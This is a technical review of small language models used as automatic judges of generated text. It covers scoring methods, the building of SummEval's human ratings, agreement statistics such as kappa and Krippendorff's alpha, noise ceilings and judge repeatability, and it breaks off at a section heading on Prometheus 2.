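# Small fine-tuned language models as judges of generated text, and their agreement with human annotators

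## What an automatic judge is and how it produces a score

An automatic judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually text written by another language model. It either scores a text for some quality, such as grammar, or picks the better of two texts. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from written instructions alone. A trained judge has been trained further on example evaluations, which changes its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Judges range from large proprietary models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service, to small ones with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which a user can often download and run on a single graphics card.

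A small example shows what the work involves. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a town council met in the old library on Tuesday, held a minute's silence for a former mayor, and then voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge, which dates from 1931, from March to September. Inspectors had found rust in the supports, and buses will take the north road in the meantime. A language model condenses the article:

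The town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from March to September. Inspectors had found rust in its supports. Buses will take the north road until the bridge reopens.

A person could rate this summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and relevance in a couple of minutes, but rating thousands of summaries this way would be difficult.

### Why people want machine ratings, and small judges to make them

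In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary, producing 12,800 annotations with four scores each. The crowd workers earned an average of 12 dollars an hour, and the experts did a second round to revisit scores on which they differed widely. A developer who changes a model every week cannot collect ratings on this scale after each change.

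The older shortcut is to count words, as in ROUGE, which was for years the default metric for summaries. It measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with one or more reference summaries. Suppose the reference for the bridge story is "Corrosion will shut the Mill Street bridge for half a year, councillors decided." The summary above contains only five of those thirteen words ("will", "the", "Mill", "Street", "bridge"), although it is accurate and more informative. Adding "not" after "will" in the reference would produce a false sentence that still contains all thirteen words.

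*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared ROUGE with the SummEval ratings summary by summary. Averaged over four criteria, the rank correlation was 0.19 when ROUGE counted single words and 0.17 when it looked for the longest shared sequence, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and 0 means no relation. ROUGE did better when Fabbri and colleagues ranked whole systems instead of single summaries and gave the metric eleven references per article. Overlap in three-word sequences then had a correlation of 0.71, on a similar scale, with the experts' ratings of factual accuracy. They suggest that this is because most of the systems copied heavily from the article, so the result is weak evidence that ROUGE can judge current models, which paraphrase freely. *References Matter* (2025) also cites an earlier finding that metrics with a reasonable correlation on weak outputs tend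 to diverge as the outputs improve.

A large proprietary model can take over the rating, and many developers use one. The case for a small judge begins with the bill. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the cost of evaluating N texts as

C = N × (αB_in + βB)

where B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the length of the judge's output, and α and β are the prices of input and output. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model handles one at a time. At illustrative prices of 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a critique of 300 cost half a cent. A hundred thousand texts then cost 500 dollars, and the developer pays it again for every new version of the model under test.

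Cost is probably the weakest argument for a small local judge in the long run, because prices for a given level of ability keep falling. Using a proprietary judge also means sending texts outside the user's network, which rules it out for some medical or company records. The owner can change the model without notice, and then this month's scores are no longer comparable with last month's; Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own method. Weights stored on the user's disk don't change. Running the largest of these small models on one graphics card does take a fairly large card, since 14 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 28 gigabytes before the model has processed anything. Laddha and colleagues ran models of up to 4 billion parameters on one older 32-gigabyte card and split those of 7 to 14 billion across two.

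### The four criteria

Asking a human rater or a machine whether a text is "good" is too vague, so evaluations divide quality into separate criteria. Much of the research uses the four that Fabbri and colleagues gave their raters.

Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another into an ordered whole. Fluency is the quality of each sentence by itself, including its grammar, capitalisation and readability. Relevance is whether the summary contains the important content of the source and leaves out the rest, and raters were to mark down repetition and padding. Consistency is whether the summary states only what its source supports, regardless of whether the source is correct.

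Each of the following versions of the bridge summary fails on one criterion and does reasonably well on the other three.

| Fails on | Summary | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Buses will take the north road until it reopens. Inspectors had found rust in its supports. The town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from March to September. | The same three sentences in reverse, so that "it" and "its" come before the bridge does |
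| Fluency | The town council vote 7 to 2 on Tuesday for close the Mill Street bridge from March to September. Inspectors had find rust in it's supports. Buses will takes the north road until it reopen. | Grammatical errors in every sentence |
| Relevance | The town council met in the old library on Tuesday. It held a minute's silence for a former mayor. It then voted on the Mill Street bridge, which dates from 1931. | All true, but the closure is missing |
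| Consistency | The town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from March to September. Inspectors had found cracks in its road surface. Buses will take the north road until it reopens. | The article reports rust in the supports |

The criteria separate different faults, but a real summary with one fault often has another, and it is not always obvious which criterion a fault falls under. One summary in SummEval, of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and the maximum 5.0 for consistency, but only 3.3 for coherence. Another summary of the same story described the incident as "caught on a manhole cover" and had unclear pronouns. It received 2.0 for consistency, 4.7 for fluency and 2.7 for coherence.

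The names are not standard either. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, scores answers for "coherency", which it defines as being clear, relevant and well structured. This definition at least partly covers three of the four criteria.

### From prompt to score

Direct assessment means giving one text a score on a scale. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *PROMETHEUS 2*, describe it as a function, which in slightly simplified notation reads

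f(i, r, a, e) = (critique, score), where the score is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The judge takes four inputs. The instruction i is the task that produced the text, here "Summarise this article in three sentences", followed by the article. The response r is the text under evaluation, here the bridge summary. The reference answer a is a model answer for comparison, such as an editor's own summary, though many set-ups leave it out. The rubric e describes the criterion and what each score on it means. A rubric for coherence might give 5 only to a text in which every sentence follows from the last and every pronoun has a clear referent, 4 to a text with one small lapse, and 1 to a series of unconnected statements.

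The judge outputs a written critique, which gives the reasons for the score, and then the score itself. For the bridge summary, the critique might be that the text moves sensibly from the decision to the reason and then to the consequence, but that the final "it" could refer to the north road as well as to the bridge. The score in this example is 4.

The order of the critique and the score matters because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A critique can therefore affect the score only if the model writes it first, rather than afterward as a justification. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing a critique before the score brought judges' scores closer to human ones, and others in which providing a reference answer did the same.

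Prompts fill these slots very differently. Liu and colleagues ask about one criterion at a time and copy SummEval's definition of it into the prompt. Laddha and colleagues ask for all four scores at once, with a single question for each criterion and a scale on which only the endpoints are labeled, "very poor" and "excellent". *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) defines each score from 0 to 4 by how closely a response matches the reference answer. The same prompt also tells the judge to consider writing style, but none of the five definitions mentions it, so a response with the right content in the wrong style has no obvious place on the scale. A score of 4 may therefore mean different things under different prompts, even when the same model is the judge.

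Pairwise ranking is the counterpart for two texts:

f(i, r₁, r₂, a, e) = (critique, choice), where the choice is r₁ or r₂.

The rubric now contains only the description of the criterion, since there are no scores to describe, and the critique compares the two texts. Given the bridge summary and its reversed version, a competent judge should choose the first for coherence without deciding whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. The choice doesn't show how good the winner is, because the better of two bad summaries still wins. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of texts. Scoring 16 summaries of one article takes 16 judgements, while comparing each with every other takes 120. The order of the two texts in the prompt can also affect the choice, which is known as position bias.

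In both formats the judge outputs text, and a program has to find the verdict in it. If the program can't, this is called a parsing failure. The parser that Laddha and colleagues wrote for single scores first looks for a number in the box that the prompt asks for. If there is none, it tries bold type, then double square brackets, then phrases like "score: 4" or "4 out of 5". As a last resort, it takes the last free-standing whole number between 1 and 5. This last rule recovers scores from some badly formatted answers, but it can also record a number that was not meant as a score. For example, if a judge did not mark its score and ended its critique of the bridge summary by mentioning the vote of 7 to 2, the parser would record a 2.

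Failures to produce a score occur mostly in very small models and in models not trained as judges. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, which used only prompted judges, models under 1 billion parameters accounted for most of the missing scores. On a simpler task, where the judge had only to reply "correct" or "incorrect", a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave a usable reply 94% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one every time. Kim and colleagues found that models with no training on evaluations often did not follow the required format. For a fair comparison, they re-ran these models until a score appeared, which they admit is impractical in regular use. Laddha and colleagues instead dropped the failed cases when computing their scores. Agreement with people is then measured only on the texts the judge scored, so readers also need to know the failure rate.

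### Two ways to read a score

The score can be the number that the judge writes, but Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with this. On some tasks, one number dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores hardly vary. Models also tend to write whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, so many texts tie.

Their method, G-Eval, works around both problems. The user describes the task and defines the criterion. From these, the model generates a short list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a clear order. The steps then go into the prompt with the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. The reasoning in G-Eval is therefore a general procedure for judging the criterion. For coherence, the model is prompted to fill in only the score, without a critique of the individual summary.

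The last step is the one that other researchers have borrowed most. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5". G-Eval uses those probabilities to average the possible scores:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge rates the bridge summary for coherence and assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. It then rates a second version, in which the sentence about buses comes before the one about rust, and assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the same scores.

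First version: 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

Second version: 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8

The most probable score is 4 in both cases, so a judge that outputs its most probable score rates the two versions equally. The average score is higher for the better-ordered version.

The model may also put some probability on tokens that are not scores, such as "The" or a line break. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides each probability by the total for the allowed scores, so that they sum to one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* gives an example of the average on a scale of 0 to 100, in which 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 produce a score of 34. If a tenth of the probability went to other tokens and the rest kept the same 60/40 split but was not rescaled, the score would be 30.6.

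Averaging needs access to the probabilities, which proprietary services do not always provide. GPT-4 did not provide them when Liu and colleagues used it, so they asked for each score 20 times, with random sampling switched on, and counted the answers. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* did the same in 2025. This multiplies the number of outputs by twenty and adds noise. With the probabilities above, twenty samples for each version of the bridge summary would fail to score the first one higher about one time in ten. A judge whose weights are on the user's own machine gives the exact probabilities in a single run, which is a practical advantage of open models regardless of how well they judge.

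Averaging usually brings scores closer to human ones, though sometimes not by much. In the SummEval tests by Liu and colleagues, which used prompted proprietary models, averaging raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. On a second measure of rank agreement, GPT-4 looked slightly worse with averaging, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how that measure treats ties. In the broader tests in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which also used models without special training as judges, the average was more accurate than the single most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

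When the same study used the average, judges that gave a verdict immediately beat judges that reasoned in writing first in 30 of 40 comparisons. One plausible explanation is that writing a critique commits the judge to one score too early. Once the judge has written that the summary has one small flaw, it puts nearly all the probability on 4, and the information in the spread of probabilities is lost. A critique can still help a person who wants to check a score, but the assumption that it also makes the score more accurate looks less safe than it did in 2023.

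### Where a trained judge learns to score

Fine-tuning turns a general model into a trained judge. The developer gathers thousands of examples, each pairing a complete input with the critique and score the judge should produce, and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make those critiques and scores more probable. The model also learns the output format from these examples. The scores and critiques, called labels, can come from a larger model or from people, and the small judge learns to imitate whichever source is used. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the comparative critiques for Prometheus 2, their open judge. Such labels are cheap and include reasons, but they train the small judge to agree with GPT-4 even where GPT-4 is wrong. The judge can therefore score well in a comparison with GPT-4 because it has learned GPT-4's habits, and only a comparison with human ratings can show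 whether it has learned anything about the quality of the text. Human labels train a judge directly on the judgements it is meant to match. Metrics were fitted to such labels before language-model judges existed. For example, S³, one of the metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tested, learned from human judgements how to combine ROUGE with similar measures. But human labels cost as much to collect as SummEval's did, and they often come without reasons. HH-RLHF, a popular set of human preferences between pairs of answers, includes neither a criterion nor a critique.

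## Human ratings and how agreement with them is measured

How well a judge agrees with people depends on who the people were and how they rated the texts. Much of the research on judges uses the ratings in SummEval, so how SummEval was built affects many of the reported correlations.

### How SummEval was made

Fabbri and colleagues drew SummEval's 100 articles at random from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories. The 16 systems that summarised them date from 2017 to 2019, and some copied whole sentences from the article while others wrote their own. Raters saw the article with five summaries at a time, in random order, and scored each summary from 1 to 5 on the four criteria. One of the five was always the summary that came with the dataset, included as a common point of comparison.

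The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, and they had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Two of the three experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it.

Neither the crowd workers nor the experts agreed well among themselves at first. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points. They could see their colleagues' scores this time, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing other scores could pull the experts toward the average, and they encouraged the experts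 to stay critical. The second round probably improved the scores, but 0.71 overstates how well three experts would agree if each worked alone.

The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd's was close to 0. The experts gave one clear and accurate summary of the story about the palace guard 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. The experts gave the summary with "camera camera camera" 1.7 for fluency, but the crowd gave it 2.8 and about the same on the other three criteria. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers let an overall impression decide all four scores, and used only the expert ratings to test metrics.

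In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one crowd worker's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowd's scores were not just noise. The workers were responding mostly to the article, because the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variance in their scores, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, it explained 18 to 34%. On the same summaries, a prompted judge with 32 billion parameters had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd. A developer who saw only the crowd correlations would reject the judge. Narayanan does not identify why the two groups differed. The crowd did not necessarily lack skill, since only the experts had a second round.

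*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, also tested all four criteria and found agreement of about zero. Its annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, so the study kept only coherence and consistency.

The spread of expert scores also differs by criterion. System averages run from 2.28 to 4.18 for coherence and from 3.15 to 4.27 for relevance. For consistency, all but five systems averaged above 4.8, and for fluency, all but four averaged above 4.7. Scores this close together make it hard to tell whether a judge can rank summaries. Coherence and relevance scores vary more, but the experts also disagreed most on those two criteria.

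### The measures

Suppose that people gave N texts the scores h₁ to h_N, and a judge gave the same texts j₁ to j_N. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²)

where h̄ and j̄ are the averages. Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank and then applies the same formula, so it measures only whether the judge puts the texts in the right order. Kendall correlation takes every possible pair of texts and counts how often the judge and the people put the two in the same order:

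τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Versions of Kendall correlation differ in how they handle tied scores. Rank measures can also be too strict. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that many text-generating systems have almost the same human score, and that Spearman and Kendall heavily penalise a metric for swapping them. For that reason, the organisers of a leading contest for machine-translation metrics have used Pearson to compare whole systems since 2014.

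Exact agreement is the share of texts on which the judge gives the same score as the people. It can be high by luck. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and a judge calls every answer correct, exact agreement is 90%, though the judge has not told a good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each side uses each score. For the judge that calls everything correct, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

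Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters. Unlike ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements as equal, it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The last two measures are in points on the scale. Mean absolute error is the average size of the judge's misses, and signed bias is the average miss with its sign, so that a positive bias means a generous judge:

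error = (1/N) Σ|jᵢ − hᵢ|

bias = (1/N) Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ)

Now suppose that people give four texts the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1 | Whether the judge's scores are all too high or too low, or too spread out |
| Spearman and Kendall | 1 | The same, and also the distance between one score and the next |
| Exact agreement | 0 | Near misses, and agreement by luck |
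| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared distances | 0.71 | The direction of the misses |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | The direction of the misses, and whether the order is right |
| Signed bias | +1 | Misses that cancel out |

Each side uses four different scores, each a quarter of the time, and both use 2, 3 and 4. Chance agreement is therefore 3 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.1875. Observed agreement is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or about −0.23.

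A judge that scores every text one point higher than people do can still tell a developer which text is best. But a developer who discards texts scoring below 4 would need to subtract a point from every score first, or they would keep texts that people rated 3. Error can also be small when a judge can't tell better texts from worse ones. For example, if people almost always give a 4, a judge that gives every text a 4 has a tiny error. A report on a judge therefore needs at least one measure of whether it ranks texts in the same order as people and one of how far its scores are from theirs.

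The choice of measure makes a large difference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts on which is better. Exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Qwen 3 8B, a small judge, had an exact agreement of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.41. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an exact agreement of 0.81 would give a kappa of 0.62 if there were two equally common verdicts. Norman and colleagues left out the pairs that people called a tie when they computed exact agreement, and the lower kappa suggests that they included those pairs when they computed kappa.

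*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) made the same point earlier about the marks that judges give. The study had nine models answer 400 trivia questions, then asked judges ranging from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo to label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The judges were given the correct answers. This is one of the easiest judging tasks, and individual people matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa that the study adopted after criticism of kappa.

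They also report that judges with over 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off in the score they gave a model. The size of this error depends on how far the disagreements cancel out. Suppose two judges each disagree with people on 8 answers out of 100. If the first accepts 8 answers that people rejected, its score is 8 points too high. If the second accepts 4 answers that people rejected and rejects 4 that people accepted, its score matches the human one. On the same set of answers, the error in the score can't be larger than the share of disagreements, so the error of more than 10 points is probably for one model, while the 90% agreement is an average over several.

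### Single texts and whole systems

To help a developer choose between two summarisers, a judge must put their average scores in the right order, but to filter out bad summaries it must be right about each one. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) sets out three ways to correlate a judge's scores with human ratings on SummEval. A researcher can average each system's scores over all the articles and correlate the 16 averages, correlate the 16 scores within each article and average the 100 results, or pool all 1,600 summaries and compute a single correlation.

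The results can be very different. In this example, three systems each summarise two articles, and each cell gives the human score followed by the judge's.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The judge's score differs from the human rating by 2 points on every summary, but its average score for each system matches the human average exactly. The Pearson correlation is therefore 1 across the system averages, but −0.14 within each article and −0.2 across all six summaries pooled together.

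Errors in different directions cancel out as the number of texts grows, so agreement on how systems rank is usually easier to reach than agreement on single texts. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66 on single answers, but its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A simple program that searched each answer for the reference answer did slightly better, at 0.99. However, the nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and even a poor judge can tell those apart. Two versions of the same model, a week apart, are much harder to rank. Averaging also doesn't correct for a judge that systematically favours one system's style, since that error is the same in every text.

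### Noise in the ratings and the human ceiling

Even a perfect judge would not have a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because the ratings contain noise. A rater may be tired, or strict, or may have missed a sentence. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that a perfect judge can expect. Such a judge would give each text the average score that it would receive from an endless supply of similar raters. The actual ratings are that score plus noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the score. The covariance of the perfect scores with the actual ratings is then just the variance of the perfect scores, and the formula for Pearson correlation reduces to

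highest correlation = √(variance of the perfect scores / variance of the actual average ratings)

*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) writes the same limit in terms of the number of raters, n:

highest correlation = √(V / (V + v/n))

V is the variance in true quality from text to text, and v is the noise variance of a single rating. If the two are equal, the limit on a judge's correlation with the average rating is 0.71 with one rater per text, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with nine. Noise lowers an imperfect judge's correlation in the same proportion. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality would correlate at 0.57 with a single rater and 0.69 with the average of three. Because the same judge can get such different results, comparing two judges tested on different sets of ratings can easily mislead.

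The fraction under the root sign is the reliability of the average ratings. It is also the expected correlation between these averages and those of a second, similar panel rating the same texts. To test this, Cumlin split the ratings in four datasets of speech, music and films into halves and predicted the correlation between the halves from one half alone. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80 for one speech dataset and both 0.73 for the films. The largest error was for another speech dataset, where the prediction was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30. He recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

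Very noisy human ratings can make a judge almost impossible to assess. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges that rate AI output on occupational tasks, the average human scores for each occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. At that reliability, the highest expected correlation between a judge and the human scores is about √0.093, or 0.30. According to the study, this ceiling depends on assumptions about the errors and is not a hard limit for every judge. For instance, a judge that shares the raters' mistakes could exceed it.

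A human annotator is a more natural and less demanding standard for a judge than perfection. The human ceiling is the agreement that one annotator reaches with the others, usually computed by leaving out each annotator in turn. The name is unfortunate because a judge can exceed this level, which can be much lower than the limit set by noise. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners' speech. Their average was so stable that a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. A machine with a correlation of 0.75 would beat a typical rater and still be far from perfect.

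Researchers sometimes conflate the two standards or compute them differently. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes them clearly but uses the reliability as the limit for an ideal model. By the derivation above, the limit is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 gives a limit of 0.80.

Narayanan computed both standards for the SummEval experts. The calculation starts from the reliability of one rater, R₁, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to find the reliability of an average of k raters:

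R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.559, so the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.792, and the limit is √0.792, or 0.890.

| Criterion | One expert against the other two | Limit for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Consistency | 0.934 | 0.982 |
| Fluency | 0.794 | 0.943 |
| Relevance | 0.595 | 0.845 |

A correlation of 0.55 would be close to the human ceiling for relevance and far below it for consistency. All of these figures are probably too high for experts working alone, because the formulas assume that raters make their errors independently, and these experts had seen one another's scores. A panel's scores can also be reliable without measuring the right thing. The crowd's average scores have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83 on every criterion but are uncorrelated with the experts' scores.

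### Texts on which people disagree

Several studies have found that model judges seem to do better than people on the texts that people dispute most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage is real. It used three sets of ratings from software engineering: 1,163 short descriptions of code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. The judges were three large prompted models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, each the best performer in the original study of its dataset.

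He and colleagues sorted the texts into groups of high, partial and low consensus. For the code descriptions, high consensus meant that all three raters gave the same score, partial that two did, and low that all three differed. For the commit messages, they used the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. A gap of 0 counted as high consensus, 1 as partial, and 2 or more as low. On every criterion, the raters did not all agree on more than a third of the texts, and about half of the commit messages had low consensus.

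Studies usually compare the judge's agreement with the median human score to the raters' agreement with one another. On low-consensus commit messages, rated for how well they explain the reason for a change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. This comparison favors the judge, because the median smooths out individual raters' quirks and is therefore easier to match than the individual scores used to measure agreement among raters.

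He and colleagues therefore measured people against the same target, comparing each rater with the median of the others. On the disputed commit messages, this human baseline was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, which was no longer statistically significant. When half of the raters sorted the messages into groups and the other half served as the comparison, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it directly with individual raters.

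On disputed code descriptions, GPT-4-turbo was still 0.43 ahead of the held-out raters under the fairer baseline when judging whether a description covered what the code does. But the way the texts were selected can favor the judge. Suppose three people rate a text 2, 3 and 5. Their disagreement puts the text in the low-consensus group, and it also counts against them when each rating is compared with the median of the other two. The 5 is off by 2.5 points and the 2 is off by 2. A judge that gives a middling 3 matches the overall median exactly. The selection doesn't penalize the judge in the same way because its ratings weren't used to choose the texts.

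To measure this effect, He and colleagues held out one human rater, used the disagreement between the other two to select the disputed texts, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the judge. The held-out rater was ahead by 0.48 for descriptions of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, on the same texts and against the same two raters, was ahead by 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater therefore gets a larger lead than the model from the same procedure, so the model's lead is no reason to call it superhuman.

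Across all texts, the judges scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, although the gap for readability was not statistically significant. On the fluency of code descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.22 for Java and 0.41 for Python, against human baselines of 0.52 and 0.56. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better. This evidence does not cover news summaries or trained judges, but the two statistical effects would arise with any judge and any subject.

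The study also proposes a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives disputed texts less weight. For each text, it takes the average distance between two human scores (C), between the judge and a human score (D), and between a human score and one drawn at random from all the human scores in the set (R). The weight w is R − C, or 0 if people differ more than random scores would. Then

agreement = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

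A judge that scores at random gets about 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. In the example that He and colleagues work through, all five scores are equally common and three people rate each text. A text with the scores 5, 5 and 5 has R = 2 and C = 0, so its weight is 2. One with 4, 4 and 3 has R = 1.33 and C = 0.67, and a weight of 0.67. One with 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0 and drops out. If the judge gives the first two texts a 4 each, D is 1 and 0.33, and the result is

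(2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

This is the only part of the study that includes small judges. On readability, five prompted models with 7 billion parameters scored between 0.61 and 0.79, and seven large ones between 0.82 and 1.01. With 124 pieces of code, the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether the large models are really better.

### Repeatability and agreement among judges

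Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same score when it rates the same text again. It is easy to measure because it requires no human ratings, but without them it can't show whether the scores are right, since a judge that gives every text a 3 is perfectly repeatable. Repeatability depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

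Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the repeatability of two small prompted judges and their agreement with human raters. A GPT-2 model wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
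| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The Llama model was more repeatable than Qwen but did worse on every comparison with people. Most of its error came from scoring too high. A user could partly correct this by subtracting 23 points, but the correlation would stay at 0.275. The 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely (0.145 to 0.405 for Llama and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen), so the study gives stronger evidence that both judges were poor than that Qwen was better.

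The two judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either had with people. They must have been wrong about some of the same answers, because a shared tendency to be generous wouldn't raise a Pearson correlation, which ignores constant shifts. A user who takes agreement between two judges as confirmation may therefore be relying on a mistake they share.

These results probably reflect the test more than the abilities of small judges in general. The GPT-2 model had only 124 million parameters, and half of its answers were no longer than 77 characters, so they are very different from the output that developers evaluate today. The judges gave one overall score for correctness, clarity, coherence and other qualities, so the scores don't show which qualities they misjudged. Their correlations were 0.59 and 0.68 for factual knowledge questions but only 0.16 and 0.13 for writing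 questions, with 60 answers in each group. The human annotators agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two annotators and a minimum of 0.939. The SummEval experts agreed much less on coherence and relevance, even after seeing one another's scores. Disagreement among the annotators here does little to explain the judges' low correlations, but few real evaluations have ratings this consistent.

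*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme. Three law students and three large language models prompted as judges rated GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how thoroughly the analyses covered each step of the argument, alpha was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the students. The judges' scores correlated with the students' average score at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings reflect a pattern shared by models rather than human judgement. On conciseness, however, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

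The students' low alpha understates how closely they agreed. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, though chance alone would produce most of that agreement because nearly all the scores were 4 or 5. Low reliability also limits how well a judge's scores can correlate with the students'. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.23 for the average of three, and the expected correlation with that average is only about 0.48 even for a perfect judge. The best of the three judges, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33, which is weak but about two thirds of the figure for a perfect judge.

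## Prometheus 2: merging a scoring model with a ranking model

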